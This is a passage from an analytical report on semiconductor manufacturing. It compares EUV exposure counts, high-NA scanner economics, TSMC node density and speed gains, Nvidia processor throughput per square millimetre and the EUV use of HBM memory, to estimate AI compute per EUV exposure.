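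Estimates of the cost of high-NA exposures also differ. Patel and Koch cite IBM's finding that a high-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a low-NA one, and conclude that it saves money only when it replaces at least three low-NA exposures. In a simulation published by SemiWiki, a high-NA exposure costs just over 10% less than two low-NA exposures. Storms (2025), of ASML, puts the saving at 20% to 35% for critical layers, though ASML sells the scanners.

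Cost matters less if scanner time is the scarce resource. Malik (2026), in *The Future Of EUV*, lists the newest high-NA model at 175 wafers an hour, or about 21 seconds per wafer. At 220 wafers an hour, a low-NA scanner needs 33 seconds per wafer for two exposures and 49 for three. At these rated speeds, a high-NA exposure saves time even when it replaces only two low-NA exposures. However, high-NA machines are still a little less dependable. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reports that they were available 84% of the time in July, against a target of 90% for the end of the year.

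High-NA also complicates forecasts of exposure counts. Harchandani expects the average for advanced logic to rise to between 25 and 30 by 2030, but counts each high-NA exposure as two low-NA ones. The forecast includes four to six high-NA exposures, and counting each of them once gives a total of about 21 to 24 actual exposures, only slightly more than in 2025. A rule that limited exposures would have to specify which count it used.

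### Why two exposures can take different amounts of time

Even among low-NA exposures, some take much longer than others, mainly because they need a higher dose (the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of photoresist). A scanner's light source has limited power, so doubling the dose doubles the time spent exposing each field, but not the time spent moving between fields or exchanging wafers.

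At twice the 30-millijoule dose ASML assumes in its ratings, an NXE:3600D would take between 22.5 seconds (its rated time) and 45 seconds per wafer, depending on how much of the rated time is spent on exposure. At 45 seconds, it would process 80 wafers an hour, close to the 75 that Dylan Patel assumes. High doses could therefore explain much of the gap between his figure and ASML's.

Cutress (2026) explains in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* that the smallest features generally need the highest doses. This is partly because EUV light delivers its energy in relatively few photons. If too few happen to land on a tiny contact hole, the hole may not open, and a higher dose makes such failures rarer. The need for higher doses reduces the benefit of going from double to single patterning. One exposure near the limit of the scanner's resolution may need a higher dose than either of the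 two coarser exposures it replaces, so exposing the layer may take more than half as long as before.

High-NA optics reduce the dose needed because they produce a sharper image. On test patterns of holes and pillars with a 29-nanometre pitch, imec needed about 60% less dose than with low-NA optics. Intel also expects high-NA to need less light per exposure for similar features. The benefit would be smaller on layers where chipmakers use the better resolution to print finer features.

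Chipmakers do not publish the dose for each layer, so the correction for dose cannot be exact, but it could be large. N3E needs about 1.36 times as many exposures as N5. If its average dose were also 50% higher (an illustrative figure), an N3E wafer would take up to twice as much scanner time. Newer nodes have more of the fine layers that need high doses, so counting exposures alone probably understates the scanner time that an older node saves.

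## How much compute a wafer gains from a newer node

Since all wafers have the same area, compute per square millimetre of silicon is a fair proxy for compute per wafer, before allowing for yield. Nvidia's Rubin does nearly seven times as many 16-bit operations per second per square millimetre as the A100. The move from 7nm to 3nm accounts for a factor of roughly three to four, and better design and higher power account for the rest. The 160-fold gain per processor in Nvidia's headline figures is larger because it also includes the effects of using shorter number formats, skipping zeros and adding a second die.

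### Density and speed

TSMC describes a new node by how many more circuits fit in a given area and how much faster they run at the same power. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the extra compute from the node itself. TSMC's *5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform featuring full-fledged EUV* (2019) reports that N5 has 1.84 times the logic density of N7 and is 15% faster. TSMC measured these gains on an Arm Cortex-A72, a small general-purpose processor core, so an AI chip may do somewhat better or worse. N3E has 1.6 times the logic density of N5 and is about 18% faster. TSMC expects most N2 customers to choose the N2P version, for which it gives 1.2 times the logic density of N3E and 18% more speed.

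Besides logic, a processor needs built-in memory (SRAM) and analog circuits, including those that send signals on and off the chip. Analog circuits shrink little because the voltages and currents they must handle do not fall much from one node to the next. From N7 to N5, SRAM density rose by a factor of about 1.35 and analog density by about 1.3, according to SemiWiki, while WikiChip puts the analog gain at 1.2. TSMC projected that a typical phone chip, with 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analog, would shrink by 35% to 40%, so the same area would hold 1.5 to 1.7 times as much.

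The shortfall was larger at the next step, because N3E's memory cells are the same size as N5's. If half of a chip is logic and nothing else shrinks, 1.6 times the logic density makes the whole chip only 1.23 times as dense. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* gives TSMC's own figure as 1.3 times for a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, and SemiAnalysis also expected a gain of about 30% for most designs. WikiChip Fuse treats 1.6 as the figure for the mixed chip, but this can't be right if the SRAM and analog parts stay the same size, because the logic would have to be four times as dense.

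SRAM began to shrink again at N2. TSMC's *2nm Platform Technology featuring Energy-efficient Nanosheet Transistors and Interconnects* (2024) reports a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre, and Jones's *IEDM 2025* (2025) gives 25 for 7nm. SRAM density therefore rose by a factor of about 1.5 over three generations, while logic density rose by a factor of 3.5.

| Step | Logic density | Whole-chip density | Speed at same power | Compute per mm² (density × speed) |
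|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 1.84× | about 1.5× | 1.15× | 1.7–2.1× |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.18× | 1.5–1.9× |
| N3E to N2P | 1.2× | 1.15× | 1.18× | about 1.4× |

The last column is calculated from TSMC's figures, with the low end for a mixed chip and the high end for pure logic. The whole-chip figure for N5 combines the gains for each circuit type in the 50-30-20 mix. From N7 to N3E, the total gain is about 2.6 to 4 times. TSMC's speed gains apply to each circuit at constant power, so a chip that takes the full gain in both density and speed will draw more power per square millimetre.

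AI processors probably belong near the high end. Rubin uses N3P, a slightly shrunken version of N3E, and has 62% more transistors than Blackwell, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Both generations join two dies of about the largest size a scanner can print, so Rubin's transistor density rose to about 1.6 times Blackwell's. TSMC's figures imply a ratio of 1.35 for a mixed chip and 1.66 for logic. This is a single comparison, and Nvidia may have filled Rubin's dies more tightly for reasons unrelated to the node. But it makes sense that a chip made up largely of arithmetic units would gain more from a newer node than a phone chip would.

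### The *Defying Moore* estimate

*Defying Moore* reports a 1.45-fold gain from 7nm to 3nm, much smaller than the 2.6- to 4-fold range. Its figure is lower mainly because it measures how much faster a chip completes a real workload, including the time the chip spends waiting for memory.

The study starts from a table of how circuits shrink and speed up, with 12nm as the baseline:

| | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
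|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circuit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |

By these figures, 3nm circuits are 2.9 times as dense as 7nm circuits and 1.6 times as fast, so a die could do about 4.7 times as much arithmetic. This is more than TSMC's figures imply even for pure logic, so the low result of 1.45 does not come from pessimistic assumptions about transistors.

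It comes from Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a task does nothing for the time spent on the other parts. The study divides a workload's running time into three shares and applies a separate speedup to each:

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw ÷ s_bw + r_c ÷ s_c + r_l ÷ s_l)

Here r_bw is the share of time limited by memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrives from memory), r_c is the share limited by arithmetic, and r_l is the share limited by latency (delays that more bandwidth or arithmetic capacity wouldn't remove). Each s term is the speedup of the corresponding share. The study sets s_bw at 1 because a chipmaker can attach the same high-bandwidth memory to a processor from any of these nodes. It sets s_c at the density gain times the speed gain, and in most cases assumes that s_l grows more slowly than density, for example with its square root.

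For language models, the study divides running time into 64% arithmetic, 26% memory bandwidth and 10% latency. Going from 12nm to 3nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, but the formula gives an overall speedup of only 2.9, because the time spent on memory bandwidth does not shrink. Going from 12nm to 7nm gives an overall speedup of 2.0, so the step from 7nm to 3nm gives 2.9/2.0, or 1.45. With a latency share of 1%, the speedup for that step is 1.4, and for workloads that spend half their time on arithmetic it is 1.2 to 1.3 or less.

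The study tested the formula by predicting how much faster the A100 would run six benchmark programs than its 12nm predecessor, the V100. The predictions were mostly close but somewhat high. For BERT, an early language model, the formula predicted a speedup of 2.3 times, and the measured speedup was 2.1. The largest error was for a recommendation system, with a predicted speedup of 1.8 times and a measured speedup of 1.2. The predictions used the actual increase in memory bandwidth from the V100 to the A100, so the results support the formula but not the assumption that bandwidth stays fixed.

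#### Which shares to use

*Defying Moore* assumes that a 12nm chip spends 64% of its running time on arithmetic, but it calculated that share for a hypothetical 3nm chip twice as fast as the H100. A slower chip spends more of its time on arithmetic, so the share at 12nm should be higher. If it were 64% at 12nm, moving to 7nm with no extra bandwidth would reduce it to 37%, whereas the study's own measurements give 73% for BERT on the A100, a real 7nm chip.

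Putting the A100's measured shares directly into the formula gives a speedup of about 2.6 from 7nm to 3nm, instead of 1.45. This estimate still assumes that bandwidth stays fixed, but it could be a little too high. The study counts an operation as limited by arithmetic if it keeps just over 20% of the chip's matrix units busy, and some of those operations would not speed up in full.

#### Memory bandwidth

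In practice, chip designers increase bandwidth along with arithmetic. The A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory moves 1.9 terabytes a second, and Nvidia lists 19.2 for Rubin, ten times as much. Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic is 13 times that of the A100, so bandwidth grew almost as much. The extra bandwidth came from more and newer memory stacks. *Defying Moore* is right that the processor's node did not provide it, and a new 7nm chip could use some of the same memory. But if memory were as scarce as EUV exposures, a 3nm processor might have little more bandwidth than a 7nm one, and its advantage would shrink towards the study's figure.

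A model from imec gives a similar result. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) simulates training a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,024 processors at seven nodes from 12nm to 1nm. Training time fell sharply at first but barely improved beyond 5nm, because memory speed increasingly limited training. Faster memory helped until the network between machines became the limit. Dividing such a small model among so many processors leaves each one little arithmetic to do between exchanges of data, so larger models would probably benefit more from nodes beyond 5nm.

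#### Old benchmarks

*Defying Moore* takes its workloads from MLPerf, a standard set of benchmarks. They include image classification, speech recognition and medical image segmentation. BERT represents today's language models. Its internal structure is similar to theirs, but it reads a whole passage at once, while a chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

This matters because reading prompts and generating text use a chip differently. Kundu and colleagues modelled a 13-billion-parameter language model running on a single A100. When the chip read 16 prompts together, arithmetic limited 96% of the time spent on matrix multiplication. When it generated text, memory limited all of that time. If bandwidth stays fixed, the *Defying Moore* formula gives a speedup of about 4 from 7nm to 3nm for reading prompts and no speedup for generating text. Large-scale training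 resembles prompt reading more than text generation.

The estimate of 1.45 for what 3nm adds is reasonable for workloads that depend heavily on memory, on chips whose memory does not improve, but not in general. For training and reading long prompts, the node's contribution is probably between 2.6 and 4.

### Four Nvidia processors at the same number format

Real chips combine the gains from process and design. The table compares four Nvidia generations by dense throughput, in teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second).

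| Processor | Node | Processor die area | 16-bit teraFLOP/s | 16-bit per mm² | 8-bit per mm² | 4-bit floating-point per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7 | 840 mm² | 312 | 0.37 | 0.74 (integers) | None |
| H100 | 5nm class | 840 mm² | About 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.4 | None |
| B200 | 5nm class | About 1,600 mm² | About 2,500 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Rubin | N3P | About 1,600 mm² | 4,000 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 21.9 |

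The Rubin throughput figures come from Nvidia's specifications, and the A100 figures and H100 die area come from *Defying Moore*. The H100 throughput is a round number for its fastest version, which has about three times the throughput of the A100. *Defying Moore* lists 756 teraFLOP/s for a 350-watt version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives Rubin's 4-bit throughput as 35,000 teraFLOP/s, 3.5 times Blackwell's, which implies 10,000 for the B200. The table assumes that the B200's throughput halves each time the numbers double in length, as throughput does between 8 and 16 bits on the A100 and H100.

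By these figures, the B200 has eight times the A100's 16-bit throughput, not the three times that Dwarkesh Patel gave. His figure for the B100 is close to the output of one of the B200's two dies. Rubin has 13 times the A100's throughput, not the 16 times that Dylan Patel gave. Per square millimetre, which accounts for the second die, the 16-bit gain over the A100 is about 4 times for the B200 and 6.7 times for Rubin.

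Design changes can increase throughput without a new node. From the H100 to the B200, both in the 5nm class, 16-bit throughput per square millimetre rose by a factor of about 1.3. Some of that gain may have come from the process rather than design, because the B200 uses a slightly improved version of the H100's process.

The other two steps changed both the node and the design. From the A100 to the H100, the gain was 3.2 times for the fastest H100 and 2.4 times for the 350-watt version. Based on TSMC's figures, the new node can account for a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. From the B200 to Rubin, 16-bit throughput rose 1.6 times, within the range of 1.5 to 1.9 implied by TSMC's figures. Nvidia seems to have gained nothing at 16 bits beyond the new node's contribution, which fits its shift to shorter formats.

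TSMC's figures predict a gain of 2.9 to 4.4 times from N7 to N3P, including N3P's small improvements on N3E. The actual gain at 16 bits was 6.7 times, so design and higher power contributed a further factor of about 1.5 to 2.3.

### How shorter numbers inflate the gain

AI models can work with less precise numbers than most scientific software. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and the chip fetches half as many bits from memory. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8) with the H100 and a 4-bit version (FP4) with Blackwell. Each change at least doubled the operations a chip could do per second, whatever the node.

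According to *Defying Moore*, the H100 trained BERT 6.7 times as fast as the A100. The H100's 16-bit throughput is only about three times the A100's. The study attributes the H100's strong result to automatic conversion to FP8, which does not depend on smaller transistors.

The effect was larger from the B200 to Rubin, where throughput rose 3.5 times at 4 and 8 bits but 1.6 times at 16. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, an analyst's post on valley.town, breaks down the 3.5. The chip has 1.4 times as many processing blocks (224, up from 160), and each block can do twice as many 4-bit multiplications per clock cycle. The remaining factor of 1.25 matches an increase in clock speed from about 1.9 to 2.4 gigahertz. The additional blocks and some of the increase in clock speed probably come from the new node. Doubling each block's 4-bit throughput was a design decision, though the denser process made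 room for it.

Nvidia also gave up performance in formats that it now considers unimportant. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at only 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. The A100, which is three generations older, can do 624 trillion. Rubin ranges from less than half as fast as the A100 to dozens of times faster, depending on the format.

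Nvidia's best-known figure for Rubin, 50,000 teraFLOP/s, also counts skipped operations. Blackwell's figure of 10,000 is dense, meaning it excludes them, so the fair comparison is Rubin's 35,000 against Blackwell's 10,000. News coverage often uses the 50,000 figure to describe Rubin as having five times Blackwell's performance, as in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

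Dividing 50,000 by the A100's 312 gives the apparent gain of 160 times. It is the product of four factors:

- 1.9 times as much silicon per processor
- 6.7 times the 16-bit throughput per square millimetre
- 8.75 times the throughput at 4 bits compared with 16 bits
- 1.43 times from counting skipped operations

The node is responsible for 2.9 to 4.4 of the 6.7, plus whatever share of the 8.75 depended on having more transistors.

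### What an older node could borrow

Of these gains, those from number formats are the easiest to bring to an older node. *Defying Moore* treats the benefits of FP8 as independent of the manufacturing process, and a 7nm chip can be designed to multiply 4-bit numbers. The 7nm A100 has no FP4 units because Nvidia designed it before AI developers wanted them.

To test how far design alone could go, the study also simulated Galileo, a 12nm processor that drops features AI does not need and moves data around the chip more efficiently. A 498-square-millimetre version ran the MLPerf workloads 2.5 times as fast as the A100 for inference (running trained models) and 2.2 times as fast for training. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 350-watt H100 for inference and 1.1 times as fast for training, although it was slower at training BERT because it lacked automatic FP8 conversion. Simulated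 chips tend to look better than finished ones, and the same improvements would help a 3nm chip. Still, the result suggests that the A100 is a poor guide to what a new 7nm design could achieve.

Dividing the performance of Rubin's design by the gain from its node gives a rough estimate of what the design would achieve on older processes. Rubin does 21.9 teraFLOP/s per square millimetre at 4 bits. Dividing by 1.5 to 1.9 gives about 12 to 15 on the B200's process, around twice what the B200 achieves. Dividing by 2.9 to 4.4 gives 5 to 7.5 on N7, which would put a new 7nm chip level with the B200. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every part of the design would work on the older process, that the chip could get enough power and cooling, and that the memory could keep up. Larger circuits would also force designers to spread the same processor over more dies, which slows communication.

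Comparing today's products overstates how much compute per wafer a chipmaker would lose by staying on an older node. Continuing to make the B200 instead of Rubin would reduce 4-bit compute per wafer by a factor of 3.5, but making a new design on the B200's process might reduce it by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.9.

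## Compute per EUV exposure, calculated node by node

N3 and the 5nm class deliver roughly the same AI compute per EUV exposure. Either can be about 30% better, depending mainly on how long the chips spend waiting for memory. N6, a 7nm-family process with only a few EUV layers, does at least as well as the 5nm class when the chip designs are equally modern, but it needs far more wafers. Memory accounts for about two-fifths of the exposures behind an AI data centre, which limits the gain from changing the logic node. Even removing EUV from every logic chip would multiply output per exposure by only about 2.5.

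Few of these results have been published, so the ratios here are this report's own calculations from published inputs unless the sentence names a source.

### N6, the 5nm class and N3

The calculation uses 5 exposures per wafer for N6, 14 for the 5nm class and 20 for N3. The N6 count is the least well supported because it comes from a single newsletter. For compute per wafer, *Defying Moore* provides both a modelled speedup on language-model workloads and raw figures for circuit density and speed. It has no column for N6, so the calculation uses its 7nm figures instead.

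| | N6 | 5nm class | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV exposures per wafer | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Workload speed (7nm = 1) | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| Workload speed per exposure | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Density × speed (7nm = 1) | 1.00 | 2.64 | 4.70 |
| Density × speed per exposure | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.235 |

With the workload speedups, the 5nm class delivers about 1.3 times as much compute per EUV exposure as N3, and N6 delivers about 2.2 times as much as the 5nm class. With the raw figures, N3 delivers 1.25 times as much as the 5nm class, and N6 delivers only 6% more than the 5nm class.

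N3 ranks above the 5nm class in compute per EUV exposure on the raw figures, but below it on the workload speedups. N3 needs 20/14, or 1.43 times, as many exposures, so it has to deliver at least 1.43 times as much compute per wafer to match the 5nm class. It delivers 1.78 times as much on the raw figures, but only 1.45/1.30, or 1.12 times, on the workload speedups. The workload speedups are lower because they include time spent waiting for memory.

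This makes it possible to say when N3 is worth its extra exposures. Suppose that a 5nm chip spends a share *a* of its running time on arithmetic and the rest waiting for memory, and that a 3nm chip of the same size has the same memory. By Amdahl's law, the 3nm chip's speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ 1.78)

This exceeds 1.43 when *a* is above about 68%. For reading long prompts, *a* is well above that level, and N3 would lead by roughly 1.2 times. When memory is the only limit, as it can be when generating text, a 3nm chip is no faster than a 5nm one, and the 5nm class leads by 1.43 times.

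The published workload speedups are probably too low for N3. With the shares that *Defying Moore* measured for BERT on the A100, the speedups are about 1.95 for the 5nm class and 2.64 for N3. N3 is then 1.36 times as fast as the 5nm class, which makes the two nearly equal in compute per exposure. The next table adds this case and two based on TSMC's density and speed figures.

| Source of the compute gain | N6 | 5nm class | N3 |
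|---|---|---|---|
| *Defying Moore*, published workload speedups | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| *Defying Moore*, with shares measured on the A100 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1 |
| TSMC, mixed chip | 1.5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| TSMC, pure logic | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| *Defying Moore*, raw density × speed | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 |

The entries are compute per exposure relative to N3. The 5nm class does not have the highest value in any row. A chipmaker that wanted the most compute from its exposures would choose N6 if the gain from newer nodes were small and N3 if it were large.

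N6's lead over the 5nm class depends on its low exposure count. On TSMC's figures, the lead would disappear if N6 needed more than about seven or eight exposures. N6 also uses more silicon than N3, taking 1.45 to 4.7 wafers to match the output of one N3 wafer, depending on the row.

### What today's chips deliver

Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, all of them good, enough for 30 of Nvidia's two-die processors. A wafer of B200s then provides 75 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, or 5.4 per EUV exposure. A wafer of Rubins provides 120, or 6.0 per exposure. Rubin therefore provides 1.1 times as much compute per exposure as the B200 at 16 bits, and nearly 2.5 times as much at 4 bits (52.5 petaFLOP/s against 21.4).

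A chipmaker that went back from Rubin to the B200 would get less compute per EUV exposure in either number format. But most of Rubin's lead at 4 bits comes from its design. If Nvidia made that design on the B200's process, N3's advantage per exposure would fall to the 1.1 to 1.3 times that TSMC's figures imply.

The same applies more strongly to 7nm. An A100 made on N6 with five exposures would deliver about 3.7 petaFLOP/s per exposure at 16 bits, less than either newer chip. N6 does well in the table above only because the comparison uses an equally modern design for every node.

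Actual output per wafer is much lower than these figures suggest. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that moving a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubin processors, or 6.4 per wafer rather than 30. Some dies are defective, and a Rubin system also needs N3 wafers for its Vera central processors, network switches and optical-link chips. Together, defects and these other chips would have to use up nearly four-fifths of the silicon to explain the whole gap, so the estimate may be cautious. At 6.4 processors per wafer, Rubin delivers about 11 petaFLOP/s per exposure at 4 bits. The ratio between nodes is more reliable than the absolute figures if both nodes have similar losses.

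### N2 may do better than N3

TSMC's figures for N2P imply about 1.4 times as much compute per wafer as N3E. If N3 takes 20 exposures, N2 provides more compute per exposure as long as it takes fewer than about 27.

The blog Live in the Future forecasts 20 to 22 EUV layers for N2. If each layer takes one exposure, N2 would deliver 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute per exposure as N3 and 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as the 5nm class. If N2 needed 28 exposures, near what Samsung reportedly plans for its 2nm process, it would match N3. A chipmaker short of EUV exposures might therefore do better moving forward a node than moving back. As with N3, this assumes that memory keeps up with the extra arithmetic.

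A single product can use more than one node. AMD's MI400 series uses N2 for the compute dies and N3 for the supporting ones, according to Chiam and colleagues. A designer could also put the supporting dies on N6 and keep the newest process for arithmetic, where it makes the most difference.

### How sensitive the comparison is

N3 and the 5nm class are close enough in compute per EUV exposure that uncertainty in the exposure counts could change which is ahead. The table shows N3's compute per exposure as a multiple of the 5nm class's, so a value below 1 means the 5nm class provides more compute per exposure.

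| Exposures, 5nm class and N3 | Gain N3 needs to break even | Workload speedups (1.12×) | TSMC's figures (1.53–1.89×) | Raw density × speed (1.78×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 19 | 1.27× | 0.88 | 1.21–1.49 | 1.41 |
| 14 and 20 | 1.43× | 0.78 | 1.07–1.32 | 1.25 |
| 14 and 22 | 1.57× | 0.71 | 0.98–1.20 | 1.13 |
| 14 and 25 | 1.79× | 0.62 | 0.86–1.06 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 20 | 2.00× | 0.56 | 0.77–0.94 | 0.89 |

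With the published workload speedups, the 5nm class leads throughout. N3 would catch up only if it needed fewer than 16 exposures, and no source gives a count that low. With the other measures, N3 leads at the most likely counts but loses its lead at 25 exposures, the analysts' figure for the original N3B. The last row is unlikely because the "10 or more" exposures given for 5nm is a minimum.

Yield could also reverse the result. N3's lead of 1.25 times disappears if its yield falls below 80% of the 5nm class's yield. A common approximation for the share of good dies is

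yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a die of 8 square centimetres, 0.07 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 57%, and 0.10 gives 45%. That small difference would be enough to put N3 slightly behind. N3E's defect density matched N5's at the same age, but the 5nm class has had about three more years to improve. In practice the penalty is smaller than the formula suggests, because chipmakers can sell a large processor with its faulty blocks switched off.

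Exposure time supports the same conclusion. If higher doses doubled the scanner time for an N3 wafer, the 5nm class would deliver more compute per scanner hour in every case, because none of the estimates gives N3 twice the compute. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the two nodes as equal and expect little from a move between them.

### Why the ratio fails for a node without EUV

For a given amount of compute per wafer, compute per EUV exposure rises as the process uses fewer exposures. A 7nm-class wafer with one unit of compute delivers 0.2 units per exposure if it needs five EUV exposures and 1 unit if it needs one. If it needs none, the ratio is undefined.

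A process can have a very high or undefined ratio and still produce little compute. For example, a factory that made one wafer a year without EUV would have an undefined ratio. The useful measure for such a process is how much compute it adds to the total.

A DUV-only processor still needs memory, and most AI memory uses EUV. Counting the memory's EUV exposures gives the processor a finite amount of compute per exposure.

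### Memory in a gigawatt of Rubin

Patel estimates that the logic and memory wafers for a one-gigawatt data centre need about 2 million EUV exposures in total. The memory wafers are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which manufacturers also stack to make HBM. Patel gives no figure for each DRAM wafer, but subtracting the exposures for logic wafers from the total leaves about 816,000 for memory, or 4.8 per wafer.

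| Wafers | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 0.08 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 4.8 | 0.82 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2.0 million |

The implied 4.8 agrees with ASML's figure of 5 EUV exposures for DRAM in 2025 (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML Investor Day takeaways*).

Logic takes 1.18 million of the 2 million exposures. If chipmakers made all the logic without EUV and left the memory unchanged, the same computing capacity would need only 0.82 million exposures. Computing capacity per exposure would rise by a factor of 2.0/0.82, or about 2.4. This is the largest gain possible from changing the logic process alone.

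More realistic changes achieve much less. The next table shows the effect of moving the 55,000 N3 wafers to an older process and increasing their number to keep total compute the same. The other wafers are unchanged. The calculation uses TSMC's figures for the gain from each node.

| Process for the main logic | Wafers needed | Total exposures, including memory | Output per exposure relative to N3 |
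|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 2.0 million | 1 |
| 5nm class | 84,000–104,000 | 2.1–2.4 million | 0.85–0.96 |
| N6 | 146,000–220,000 | 1.6–2.0 million | 1.0–1.2 |
| N7, DUV only | 146,000–220,000 | 0.9 million | 2.2 |

Even with the most favourable of these gains, N6 saves less than a fifth of the exposures and needs nearly three times as many logic wafers. Only a process that uses no EUV greatly reduces the number of exposures.

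The table assumes that memory depends on total compute. The *Defying Moore* workload speedups, which favour older nodes most, instead assume that every processor has the same memory, whatever its node. Replacing N3 processors with 5nm ones then takes 12% more processors and 12% more memory. Counting memory exposures as well as logic reduces the 5nm class's lead from 1.3 times to about 1.1 times, and N6's from 2.8 to 1.2. A set of DUV-only processors would need 45% more memory than N3 processors, which lowers the ceiling from 2.5 to 1.7 times.

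### Which memory uses EUV

The three main DRAM makers differ widely in their use of EUV. They name recent generations with letters instead of lengths. Samsung and SK hynix use 1a, 1b and 1c, and Micron uses 1α, 1β and 1γ.

| DRAM generation | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a or 1α | 5 layers | 1 layer | None |
| 1b or 1β | Unknown | 4 layers | None |
| 1c or 1γ | 5 to 7 layers | 5 or more layers | 1 layer |

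The SK hynix counts come from TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, which relays a report by ZDNet Korea. Van Gerven gives the five layers for Samsung's 1a generation. TrendForce first relayed a count of up to seven for Samsung's 1c, but Lee (2025) later reported that Samsung had cut its planned EUV layers by 30% to improve yields, which may explain the lower estimates. Micron's single layer on 1γ also comes from the Korean press, through TrendForce's *Micron Pioneers 1γ DDR5 Samples with Reduced EUV Use* (2025).

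Micron almost certainly made the DRAM in its HBM3E, the generation of memory used with Blackwell processors, without EUV. Clarke's *Micron ships 1β DRAMs made without EUV* reports that the company used DUV immersion scanners and multipatterning for its 1β process, and planned to make high-bandwidth memory on it. The teardown firm TechInsights later opened a Micron HBM3E stack from an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell product, and found 12 DRAM dies made on 1β (*High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*). TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip*, which analyzes an ordinary memory chip, also describes 1β as non-EUV.

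The next generation, HBM4, continues the pattern. Micron (2025) says it builds its HBM4 on 1β. SK hynix uses its 1b process, which has four EUV layers. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Fuels HBM4 Race* (2026), Samsung has moved to 1c and makes the logic die at the bottom of each stack on a 4nm process. Counting only DRAM layers leaves out the EUV exposures for that logic die.

The amount of EUV-free memory in Rubin is less certain. According to Mujtaba, Micron announced that it began volume shipments of HBM4 for Vera Rubin in early 2026. But Wccftech reports that SemiAnalysis did not expect Nvidia to use Micron's HBM4 in the Rubin line, and Chiam and colleagues say that Micron lags its rivals in reaching the speeds Nvidia wants.

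TrendForce (2025) projected that SK hynix would ship 59% of HBM in 2025, with about 20% each for Samsung and Micron. If those shares applied to HBM4, and Samsung used six EUV exposures per wafer, the average would be about 3.6 exposures per wafer. Excluding Micron, it would be about 4.5, close to the 4.8 that Patel's total implies. These averages are only a guide to Rubin's memory, since its DRAM wafers also include conventional memory, of which each Vera processor has 1,536 gigabytes.

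### How memory moves the ceiling

The maximum savings from logic rise quickly as memory uses less EUV. The table uses Patel's wafer numbers and varies only the exposures per DRAM wafer.

| EUV exposures per DRAM wafer | Total exposures per gigawatt | Most that EUV-free logic could raise output per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Micron's 1β) | 1.2 million | No EUV ceiling |
| 1 (Micron's 1γ) | 1.4 million | 8 times |
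| 3.6 (HBM4 at 2025 market shares) | 1.8 million | 2.9 times |
| 4.8 (implied by Patel) | 2.0 million | 2.5 times |
| 7–10 (ASML's forecast for 2030) | 2.4–2.9 million | 1.7–2.0 times |

Including Micron at its 2025 market share raises the ceiling modestly, from 2.5 to 2.9 times. If all memory were like Micron's 1β, total exposures would fall from 2 million to 1.2 million even with N3 logic unchanged, and output per exposure would be 1.7 times as high. This gain is larger than a chipmaker would get by moving all its N3 logic to N6, and it would not require a new processor design.

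The difficulty is supply, because Micron makes only about a fifth of the world's HBM, and SK hynix and Samsung have built their processes around EUV. An industry source cited by TrendForce says that replacing one EUV layer with DUV multipatterning is fairly easy for now, but that it gets much harder beyond three layers. SK hynix's 1b process already has four EUV layers.

Giving up EUV also means less dense memory. Micron says in *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* that 1γ fits over 30% more bits on a wafer than 1β, and credits EUV. The 1γ generation also introduced new transistors and circuit layouts, so EUV's contribution may be smaller. A factory that replaced 1γ with 1β would need about 30% more wafers to make the same amount of memory. Using more wafers to save exposures is a good trade when exposures are the only scarce resource, but memory makers are also short of factory space.

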